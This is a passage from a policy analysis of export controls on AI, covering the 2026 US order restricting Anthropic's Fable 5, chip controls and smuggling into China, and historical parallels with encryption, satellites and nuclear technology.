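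The order probably helped GLM-5.2 to some extent. News reports presented the order and the model's release together, and Haitham Mengad, who runs a music start-up, told Hürriyet Daily News that losing Fable 5 was "a powerful moment" for seeing open models as an alternative. But GLM-5.2 was also strong and cheap, and it came out four days after the order, so the weekly figures can't be used to separate the order's effect from the model's own appeal. The figures don't support Lo's prediction that most foreigners would switch to Chinese models, though a ban of less than three weeks was a weak test of it.

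### After Fable 5 returned

Business customers in the United States mostly stayed with Anthropic or came back. In July, 43.5% of American businesses paid for its models, up 1.1 percentage points from June, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, which uses spending data from Ramp's business customers. The figure reached 43.8% in August. Anthropic also retook the lead from OpenAI in July in card payments tracked by Slash, another financial company, according to its *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026). *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* reports that Anthropic's revenue growth suffered in June, mainly because of the order, but had since rebounded.

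These figures leave out foreign companies, which had the most reason to worry about a second ban. They also count any payment to Anthropic, not only those for Fable 5, which sold less well than expected. By August, businesses were spending more on Opus 5, a smaller and cheaper model that Anthropic launched in late July. Fable 5 was expensive, and Anthropic required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days.

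Open-weight models kept gaining share after the ban ended. Vercel reports that their share of spending on its service more than doubled in July to 8.6%, and that over 90% of the growth went to Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot released Kimi K3 that month, so the increase again looks like the effect of better models. A delayed reaction to the order could also have contributed, since companies need time to test a replacement.

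Competition did change how Anthropic sold Fable 5. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, argues that OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and perhaps Kimi K3, forced Anthropic to drop its plan to charge all subscribers extra for the model. The more expensive subscriptions began including it on 20 July. That pressure would have existed without the order, and GPT-5.6 had also been restricted until 9 July.

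The episode also gives mixed evidence for the prediction that people want a model more after losing it. Interest rose at first. Anthropic's statement on X received 13.3 million views, and its announcement of the ban drew more attention on the technology forum Hacker News than the launch had. But the Hacker News post announcing Fable 5's return got only 60 points and 12 comments, and many users complained about the new limits. The early attention may have reflected anger at the government more than demand for the model. Fable 5 had also been on sale for just three days, so few people had time to form a habit of using it, and the version that came back was less convenient than the original.

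### What the interruption cost

*Quantitative Analysis* reports that the research firm Forrester judged the direct losses to be limited, because companies had not had time to build Fable 5 into their systems. The revenue and adoption figures fit this view, as does the GPT-5.6 case, in which most customers waited 13 days for a model they had never used.

The damage was more serious for some small companies. Legion LegalTech, an American company with Canadian developers, sued the government on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order. It called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). A company that depends on foreign staff would have had a problem even if Anthropic had been able to check nationality and keep serving Americans.

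The more lasting damage may be to trust. Oren Michels, who runs the software company Barndoor AI, told Hürriyet Daily News that large companies no longer buy from only one AI developer. Arranging a second supplier is a cheap precaution after a sudden ban, and it makes the next switch easier. But Michels dates the change to the past year and a half, and a company that keeps a Chinese model in reserve may still use an American one.

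### Responses abroad

The order applied to allies and adversaries alike. Constantin reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access, while some American testers kept Mythos Preview. European leaders met Donald Trump and the heads of AI companies at the G7 summit in France that month. They did not discuss the order, and the meeting produced nothing conclusive on access, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI.

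RUSI expects the order to strengthen the push for "AI sovereignty", meaning AI that a country can develop and run without depending on foreigners. It notes that, around the same time, the European Commission presented measures to support European AI tools and computing infrastructure, and a British industry group that includes BAE Systems and Thales UK announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Neither announcement is good evidence of a response to the order, because legislation and industrial partnerships on this scale take months to prepare, so both must have been under way before 12 June. But the loss of Fable 5 gave their supporters a new argument.

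Other projects clearly predate the order. Chile's president announced Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, in February 2026, and South-East Asia, India and the Gulf states already had their own models. European customers had worried about an American cut-off since at least 2025, when Microsoft promised to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. The Chinese company 360 unveiled its rival to Mythos two weeks after the order, which is hardly enough time to have built it.

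Many countries will find it easier to adapt an open-weight model than to train their own, and Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Using an open-weight model protects Singapore from a sudden cut-off but does not guarantee access to later versions. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Hürriyet Daily News that if governments consider Mythos-level models risky, China will not want them to be open either.

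## Export controls on AI chips

The June order restricted finished models. Since 2022 the United States has also restricted exports of the chips that developers need to train and run them. A country cut off from American models can build its own only if it has enough computing power, so chip controls could slow the development of substitutes that critics of restriction expect. But the controls might also speed it up by pushing China to make its own chips.

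### From the 2022 controls to the remote-access rule

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips above certain performance limits, and a year later it tightened the limits. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, then developed the H20, a weaker chip that complied with them. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before April 2025, when the department began requiring a licence for that chip too. The United States lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025, but China then restricted imports of the chip.

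The same thing happened with the more powerful H200. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to China, and in January the Commerce Department began to consider licences case by case. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the new rule could allow exports of up to a million chips. A Commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived by mid-July (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August but had to keep most of their allowances outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). In early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in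 Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Later that month Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

Chinese companies could legally rent banned chips in other countries. China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) quotes an investor who described chips in Malaysia as "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in". *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites an analyst's estimate that data centres abroad supplied roughly 30% of Chinese companies' AI computing power.

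A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this arrangement. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, said the rule should stop companies from using remote computing to evade existing restrictions. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies operating there.

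### How many chips smugglers bring in

Smuggling seems to have grown as legal supply shrank. In testimony to Congress in 2025, the policy analyst Gregory Allen said there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, when the controls tightened. By mid-2024 journalists had interviewed members of eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. But the controls were not the only change, because demand for AI chips also rose worldwide after ChatGPT launched in late 2022.

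In one of the main estimates, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, put the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips provided about 10% of China's capacity for training models, but the share could have been as low as 1% or as high as 40%.

In April 2026, Epoch AI published a newer estimate of the computing power smuggled into China up to the end of 2025. Its median is the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China and 3% of the world's. Those shares imply that China had only about 9% of the world's AI computing power, leaving aside what it rented abroad.

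The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first method, which gave a median of 530,000 chips, starts with known cases of chips leaving the legal supply chain and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The true total is 1.25 times what investigators find if they detect 80% of smuggled chips, but ten times if they detect 10%. The second method, which gave 700,000, multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. Its inputs are just as uncertain, since a seller might handle 200 chips a year or 12,000.

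The known cases alone add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. A few large ones account for most of that:

| Alleged smuggler | Chips | Value at manufacturers' prices |
|---|---|---|
| Employees of Supermicro, an American server maker | about 80,000 | $2.5 billion |
| Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company | 50,000 | about $1.7 billion |
| Aperia | about 10,000 | $250 million |
| Li Ming | about 5,600 | $140 million |

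Courts have not yet tested most of these allegations. US prosecutors indicted the Supermicro employees over the full $2.5 billion, but the indictment explicitly describes only $510 million worth of servers as reaching China. The Megaspeed figure is the gap between the 136,000 chips the company imported and the 86,000 that Nvidia found in its data centres, so some of the chips may be elsewhere.

Trade statistics also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation, used Chinese government records to trace some restricted Nvidia chips to public universities and research institutes.

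Before the H20 ban, China was importing more than $1 billion worth of H20s a month. During the ban, from April to July 2025, smugglers brought in just over $1 billion worth of AI chips in total, according to a Financial Times report that Epoch AI cites. That replaced about a third of the lost imports by value but nearly all of their computing power, because many of the smuggled chips were B200s, which are far more powerful. But the B200 was banned before April, so smugglers would probably have brought in many of them anyway.

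Demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall when the United States lifted the H20 ban. This suggests that some buyers had turned to smugglers only because they had lost their legal supply. In the terms used for AI models, this is diversion, which can explain the fall even if the ban didn't make anyone want the chips more.

### What smuggled chips cost

Smuggled chips cost much more than legal ones, while resold access to Claude costs Chinese customers about 14 cents for every dollar Anthropic would charge. A reseller can split one cheap subscription among several customers, but a smuggler has to obtain another server for each sale.

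The premium has also grown. Epoch AI put it at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price in the 2024 and 2025 cases it studied. In June 2026 a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips cost more than 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in China and about $400,000 in the United States, according to 快科技's *对华禁售有钱也能买到* (2026). The Chinese price had doubled in six months, according to TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026). Ferreira (2026) found in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* that by late November sellers were asking up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price.

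A company can therefore buy only about a fifth as many smuggled servers as an American competitor with the same budget can buy legally. The break-even test counts the people who get a model, but for chips, the number of chips matters more than the number of buyers. Even if every Chinese developer that wanted B300s found a seller, they could still end up with far fewer chips than they would have bought on the open market.

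Prices rise when supply falls, so high prices alone do not show that the ban made the chips more desirable. The buyers' other purchases suggest that they simply needed computing power. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that they also bid up repurposed gaming chips and five-year-old A100 servers, which tripled in price to as much as $82,000. *Nvidia's Desktop Chips Become China's Fallback for AI Training* (Liu) reports that ByteDance and others have found that they can train models on large numbers of linked desktop chips. Buyers would have less reason to settle for old or legal chips if the ban itself were the attraction.

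Rental prices followed a similar pattern after the November rule. The cost of renting a B300 in China rose by nearly 10% from mid-November, while in the United States it fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19, according to 方 (2026), in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*. Because the American price fell, a worldwide surge in demand is unlikely to have caused the Chinese increase.

Reports conflict on how many B300s are available. 方 reports that resellers in Shenzhen said they had run out, but *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) describes thousands going up for sale after the rule. Some of these may have come from data centres that could no longer serve Chinese customers. One Shenzhen seller also supplied Russians and Iranians.

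### Whether Chinese chips are replacing Nvidia's

Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, is Nvidia's main rival in China. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) gives figures from the research firm IDC for the first half of 2026:

| | Chips shipped in China | Share of market | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 678,000 | 34% | −44% |
| Huawei | 572,000 | 28% | +86% |
| All suppliers | 2,008,000 | 100% | not given |

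Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer chips than a year earlier, while shipments of the type of AI chip that Huawei and most other Chinese suppliers make rose by about 450,000. Chinese suppliers therefore filled most of the gap in the number of chips. These counts exclude smuggled B200s and B300s and don't adjust for chip performance, so they don't show whether China gained or lost computing power overall.

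Huawei says its Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's in China, though it concedes that Nvidia's share is hard to measure (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026). IDC's figures contradict the sales claim for the first half of the year, but at those growth rates Huawei could well have overtaken Nvidia since.

Huawei is much further behind in total output. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, based on the number of chips and the power of each. They expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but not to catch up, because export controls limit its best ways of expanding. The Straits Times reports in *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) that Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, goes on sale in 2027 and will still trail Nvidia's best.

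Some of Huawei's earlier output also depended on foreign factories. In 2025 SemiAnalysis expected that within nine months Huawei would use up its stock of chip components made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips. It forecast that SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, would soon have enough capacity to take over. But Kok and colleagues report that SMIC was running at 98% of capacity in November 2026 and that DeepSeek faced a wait of more than a year for the latest Chinese chips.

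Chinese developers use domestic chips more for running models than for training them. Beijing has encouraged this by letting companies buy limited numbers of Nvidia H200s for training while asking them to run their models on Chinese processors. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that Nvidia still dominates the training of the most advanced models. *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (Outlook India, 2026) reports that researchers have found traces of banned Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, in Chinese models. The strength of models such as Kimi K3 is therefore poor evidence that Chinese chips have replaced American ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, says China is close to the frontier because of smuggled and rented Nvidia chips and distillation.

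### A protected market or a shortage

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued that the controls encourage China to develop chips that will compete with Nvidia's. On this view, the United States gave Huawei a protected market. Huang has an obvious interest in selling more chips, but Huawei's growth fits his argument. So does the decision, reported by 方, by Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance to move part of their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese chips.

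China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, which is a harder problem for Huang's argument. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and included chips in its Made in China 2025 plan the next year. Some of Huawei's growth would have happened without the controls. Researchers could estimate how much by comparing Chinese investment in AI chips with Chinese investment in chips that the United States did not restrict, since the older programmes supported both.

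Beijing also protects China's chip market. It limited imports of Nvidia's H20 and H200 after Washington had allowed them, even though Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's products. According to Reuters, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia chip that complies with US rules, at a total list price of over $35 billion. In *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, Deng (2026) names geopolitics and the drive for self-reliance as causes of Nvidia's retreat.

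The controls may nevertheless explain why Beijing refuses chips it could have. Washington has banned, allowed and restricted the same products within a few months, so Beijing has good reason not to depend on them. Tan Kong Yam, an economist in Singapore, told Kok and colleagues that China had learned it could not rely on the goodwill of American executives. If so, lifting a restriction does not reverse the shift to substitutes that the restriction started. This is the best evidence from the chip market for the Stimson Center's point that countries remember a cut-off after it ends. But Beijing may also be refusing the chips as part of a policy of self-sufficiency that it would have pursued without the controls.

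The opposite view is that the controls work, because Chinese developers remain short of computing power. In November 2026, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reported that the U.S. government and American AI companies were closing off methods that Chinese developers had long relied on. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the new rule "sets everyone back in China" and could delay a future version of its Hunyuan model. Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term data centre plans. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would have served ByteDance.

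Small developers are more exposed than large ones. An analyst told Kok and colleagues that Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu had invested early in their own data centres, while Moonshot and MiniMax might have to rent capacity from their rivals. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model available in early December, so a capacity shortage at Moonshot could affect users well outside China. Any such effect will take months to appear, because Moonshot released the model two weeks before the rule came into force.

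The controls help Chinese chipmakers by limiting foreign competition, but they also make Chinese AI developers pay more for fewer and weaker chips. Experts quoted in AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) likewise expected less access to chips in the short term and more incentive to develop Chinese ones. The controls would increase China's total computing power only if the extra chips it makes because of them provided more computing power than the foreign chips it loses. That is very unlikely to have happened yet, because Huawei is so far behind Nvidia, but it could happen in the 2030s if Chinese factories keep improving.

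### Why chips are easier to control than models

Unlike leaked weights, a smuggled server is useful only to whoever holds or rents it. Smuggling 660,000 chips' worth of computing power took years and billions of dollars, whereas one anonymous user leaked LLaMA's weights in an afternoon. The largest open models also need chips to run, so hardware controls limit what people can do even with weights they have already downloaded.

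Few companies can make advanced chips. Nvidia relies on TSMC to manufacture its designs, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The United States can therefore restrict supply by persuading or compelling a handful of companies. It also applies its rules to foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. Models have no comparable bottleneck, since dozens of companies in several countries can now train them.

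Chips are also slower to copy than AI models. Open-weight developers matched the cyber abilities of closed models in four to seven months, but Huawei still cannot match Nvidia's best chip four years after the first controls. Even a rival chipmaker that knows how a chip works needs new factories, machines and suppliers to make its own.

Inspectors can also count chips, whereas no inspection could establish how many copies of a leaked file exist. Nvidia, for example, could compare the servers Megaspeed imported with those in Megaspeed's data centres. Counting is not foolproof, however. Allen describes smugglers who prepared for an inspection by copying the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines.

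The November rule reflects this difference. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced export controls on some model weights and a worldwide licensing system for chips. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce either. The new rule formally removed the category for weights but extended the controls on chips to customers who use the chips from another country.

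## Earlier export controls: encryption, satellites and nuclear technology

The United States restricted exports of other advanced technologies for decades before it restricted AI chips, and enough time has passed to judge some of the results. It lifted most of its limits on exporting encryption software in 2000, when dozens of other countries were already making their own. Its rules on satellite exports cost American manufacturers some sales, though analysts disagree about how many. Controls on nuclear technology seem to have slowed weapons programmes without stopping all of them.

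### PGP and the limits on key length

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For much of the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition. Until 1996 the State Department controlled exports of products with keys longer than 40 bits, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*.

Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. There are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys and 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. At that speed, it would have found a 40-bit key in about three seconds.

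In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. Other people put it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. The US Customs Service investigated Zimmermann for about three years on suspicion of exporting munitions, but prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. Supporters printed the program's source code in books, which could legally leave the country, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the software.

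The investigation gave PGP a lot of publicity and may have made people want it more. But PGP was free and much stronger than the encryption American companies could export, so it would probably have attracted many users even without the controls.

In late 1996 the government moved control of non-military encryption exports to the Commerce Department, which allowed exports with 56-bit keys if the manufacturer submitted a plan for "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain a user's key. The department simplified the rules on 14 January 2000. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), the department would review products before sale and keep the power to examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and "nations of concern". Pressure for change came from foreign competition, but also from court challenges based on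 the right to free speech and from several bills in Congress, which the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes.

### What the 1999 survey found

Seven months before the new rules, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. An earlier survey had found 656 from 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used strong methods such as Triple DES or the Swiss-designed IDEA. They judged that foreign products were, on average, about as good as American ones.

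A foreign buyer could therefore get strong encryption without American help. But the survey isn't evidence that the controls created the foreign industry, because it has no comparison case without controls. Online commerce was growing quickly and would have increased demand for encryption anyway. The researchers also found the 149 additional products in only three weeks, mostly through web searches, so some may have existed unnoticed in 1997. For example, Mexico's count rose from one product to six because the researchers discovered a single company.

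The survey had counted 963 American products by 1997, but Hoffman and colleagues did not update that figure, so nobody can compare growth in the United States with growth abroad. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group that opposed the controls, paid for part of the work.

The way foreign companies won customers is better evidence that the controls helped them. The Estonian company Cybernetica advertised "long keys and no backdoors". The German company Brokat sold software that added 128-bit encryption to American browsers, which export rules limited to 40 bits abroad. A US government advisory committee reported in 1998 that Brokat had gone from almost nothing to half the European internet-banking market in four years. By then, encryption made up no more than a tenth of its revenue, because it had used its first product to sell banks other software. In this case, the restriction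 helped a foreign rival enter a much larger market than the one the government was trying to control.

Brokat may not be typical. The Commerce Department and the National Security Agency found in a 1996 study that American software still dominated world markets, although some customers chose foreign products because American encryption looked weaker. Other countries had their own experts. When the US government invited designs for a new encryption standard in 1997, ten of the 15 candidates came from abroad. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that the technology was not "slipping away" from the United States, because the expertise was already widespread. If it was, the controls had little chance of keeping encryption scarce, and they can't be the main reason other countries had it.

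### Satellites without American parts

Controls on satellites gave foreign manufacturers a similar selling point, even though a satellite is much harder to copy than a program. The US government had regulated commercial satellites as arms since 1976 and moved them to the Commerce Department's looser rules in 1996. That year, a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite failed. Two American companies, Loral and Hughes, allegedly helped China work out why this and an earlier launch had failed, which raised fears that they had also helped its missile programme. Congress responded with a law that put satellites back under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) from 1999, as Hoffner (2020) explains in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*.

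Under ITAR a manufacturer needed approval even to discuss technical details with a customer or an insurer. *The effects of export control on the space industry*, a 2006 essay in The Space Review, reports that the American share of the market for commercial communications satellites fell from an average of 83% before 1999 to 50%. A 2007 Air Force study put the American share of all satellite manufacturing at 41%, down from 63%.

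Some buyers switched because of the rules. By 2006 Chinese operators had ordered at least six satellites from European and Israeli companies and none that were subject to US controls. Arabsat chose the European manufacturer Astrium over its usual American supplier in 2003, mainly because it feared that licensing would delay delivery. American companies also stopped bidding for some foreign contracts. The Space Review essay estimates the total loss since 1999 at $2.5 billion to $6 billion.

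In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began to market "ITAR-free" satellites, which had no American parts and could therefore be launched on Chinese rockets. Chinese launches were attractive partly because of their price. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier* reports that a Chinese launch bid may have been as much as 40% below those of Western competitors. In 2008 Alcatel's successor, Thales Alenia Space, was building an ITAR-free satellite, Palapa-D, for a Chinese launch (Via Satellite, 2008).

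### How much of the decline the rules caused

Hoffner thinks the rules get too much of the blame. The American share recovered to 69% in 2013, while satellites were still under ITAR. It had fallen most when the dot-com boom collapsed and the American satellite companies Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt. A recession explains falling sales more easily than a falling share, but it could have lowered the American share if American customers, who often bought American satellites, cut back more than others.

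The timing also weakens the case against the rules. The industry records a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, usually two or three years after the order. Many of the satellites behind the high share of 1996 to 1998 were therefore ordered under earlier arms controls, before the rules were loosened in 1996. The first ITAR-free satellite launched in April 2005, too late to explain most of the decline.

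The recovery contradicts William Reinsch, a former head of US export controls, who said in Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011) that the lost share was "permanently lost". By then the share had been returning to its old level for two years, and Reinsch was running a trade group that lobbied for access to foreign markets. But the recovery doesn't show that the rules were harmless, because the American share might have been even higher without them.

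Contracts that specific, named buyers moved elsewhere are better evidence than market shares. In the 2007 study, companies said licensing problems had cost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006. That equalled 17% of the industry's foreign sales but only about 1% of its total revenue. The companies had an interest in looser rules, so the true loss may have been smaller. Via Satellite (2000) acknowledged that it might be impossible to say exactly how much of the decline the controls had caused.

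A later investigation showed that some of the apparent substitution was really diversion of American parts. Thales's most profitable ITAR-free model, the Spacebus 4000, contained American parts that suppliers such as Aeroflex had provided without obtaining export licences. By 2013 Thales had given up its ITAR-free range. In 2014 the United States moved commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's rules but kept the ban on sales to China.

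### Nuclear supplier controls

The main nuclear exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Finally a Functional Regime* describes the early group as incomplete, because France opposed making sales conditional on inspections of all the buyer's nuclear facilities. Members did not meet between 1978 and the 1990s, while Iraq and Pakistan were working on nuclear weapons.

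The political scientist Lisa Langdon Koch found in *Frustration and Delay* (2019) that supplier controls delayed and frustrated nuclear weapons programmes. Even if controls never make a bomb impossible, a delay can matter because it gives a government more time to change its mind. Koch's 2023 book *Nuclear Decisions* describes leaders repeatedly deciding whether to speed up or reverse a programme as their resources and the threats they face change.

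Supplier controls may also get credit for restraint that sanctions produced. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that the threat of American sanctions has worked well since the late 1970s, but that its successes are largely hidden because governments that depended on the United States never started a nuclear weapons programme. The visible cases are therefore mostly those where the threat failed.

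Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, thinks export controls are becoming less effective. Kemp argues that nearly all states could now build a basic 1960s gas centrifuge, which spins uranium gas to concentrate the form needed for a bomb, without foreign help or controlled materials. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), Kemp thinks policymakers rely too much on restricting sales, though controls can still help against countries with less technical skill, such as Libya or Iraq in the past.

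*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) found that countries that received civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually acquire them, even when the help consisted only of training scientists or supplying research reactors. If restriction generally sped up proliferation, sharing nuclear technology should have slowed it instead. But governments already considering a bomb may have been more eager to ask for civilian help, which would make the assistance look more influential than it was.

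Others doubt that civilian programmes are so dangerous. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, accepts that they give a country more of the skills needed for a bomb but argues that they also make a secret weapons project easier to detect and sanctions more costly to the country. Gibbons, in *Supply to Deny*, adds that suppliers have used nuclear assistance to strengthen efforts against proliferation. This resembles Gomes's case for supervised access to AI. But both replies concern supply with conditions attached, so they don't support selling to every buyer.

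### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch company in the 1970s and took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. He later ran a network that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. In the terms used for AI models, the first transfer was leakage and the later sales were diversion.

The network used factories and dealers in countries with weaker controls. Blackford (2005) examines its activities in Malaysia and South Africa, neither of which had adequately enforced nuclear export controls. Blackford also blames gaps in the international system, including too little intelligence sharing and too few checks on equipment with both civilian and military uses.

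Khan's customers had military and political reasons to want a bomb, which explain their demand without assuming that the controls increased it. His network still shows how much one insider can weaken export controls. But Libya needed thousands of precise parts and the skill to assemble them, as well as the stolen designs. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts made in Malaysia, and two months later Libya gave up its programme without a working enrichment plant.

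### Why some controls held better than others

| | Encryption | Satellites | Nuclear weapons technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other suppliers | Hundreds of companies | Two large European companies and some smaller ones | A few countries, most of them in one suppliers' group |
| Copying | Anyone could copy the software | Required factories and costly test chambers | Designs were easy to copy, but plants were not |
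| Scarce materials | None | Specialised parts | Enriched uranium or plutonium |
| Buyer's prior motive | Very common | Common among satellite operators | Rare among governments |

When a technology has few suppliers, a government has fewer companies to persuade or police. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that competition among nuclear suppliers helps buyers, while powerful states can "thwart" sales, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. Even so, the sales that get through can be expensive to counter. In the early 1980s, a Japanese and a Norwegian company sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers. Takshashila Institution's *Technology Denial Regimes* (2026) reports that the machines cost $17 million and that the US Defense Department estimated the cost of compensating for them at $30 billion. Soviet designers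 were already making their submarines quieter, so the machines may not account for all of that cost.

### Where weights and API access fit

Before a leak or public release, the developer may be the only supplier of a model's weights. Afterwards, anyone with a copy can supply everyone else, as happened with PGP and LLaMA. Nobody could have withdrawn access to PGP once copies were circulating. With API access, the developer remains the only original source, and resellers depend on accounts it can close. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) stress in *Sovereign by necessity* that governments, even allied ones, can lose such access within days, as happened in June 2026.

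The number of rival suppliers depends on what the buyer wants a model to do. Many developers offer a good programming assistant, but far fewer offer the best hacking abilities. Woodward and Rogoyski describe British and American government tests in July 2026 in which the open-weight Kimi K3 tried to exploit 41 recent flaws in a browser component. It never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less help from those models. GLM-5.3 has since shown stronger hacking abilities, so restricting one country's models may not keep such abilities scarce for long.

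Weights are as easy to copy as encryption software, which is one reason Gomes doubts that any country acting alone can contain open-weight models. An API customer cannot copy the model, but can copy some of its abilities through distillation. A model available only through an API is therefore harder to copy than encryption software but easier to copy than a satellite.

The weights of large models are easier to control than encryption because running them takes scarce hardware. PGP ran on a home computer, whereas the largest models need dozens of specialised chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that anyone using AI to automate banned research would usually need both a capable model's weights and unmonitored chips. Gomes therefore proposes building checks into the chips to record or limit what people do with openly available weights. This would work less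 well for small models, which already run on ordinary computers.

An API customer doesn't need such chips, because the model runs on the developer's. Restricting API access therefore works best against people without large computers of their own, including most casual attackers.

People's reasons for wanting a model before any restriction differ less between downloadable weights and API access. Useful software is as widely wanted as encryption was, whether people get it as a file or through an API. Companies that want privacy and criminals who want to avoid oversight have an extra reason to prefer weights. Far fewer people want to build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, so a restriction limited to those abilities has fewer determined people to stop, as nuclear controls did.

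### How long a control lasts

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) describes buyers as weighing the value of a capability against the cost of getting it. Controls raise that cost, which mainly deters buyers who were already close to giving up. As the capability becomes cheaper to reproduce, more people find it worth the effort, and the controls may eventually become too expensive to enforce.

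How long a control delays a buyer depends on how fast the cost of the capability is falling. If the control multiplies the cost by m and the cost halves every h months, the delay is h × log₂(m) months. A control that triples the cost therefore causes a delay of about 13 months if the cost halves every eight months, but almost 16 years if it halves every ten years. These figures are invented, but they show why equally strict controls could delay a weapons programme for many years and access to an AI model for about one year.

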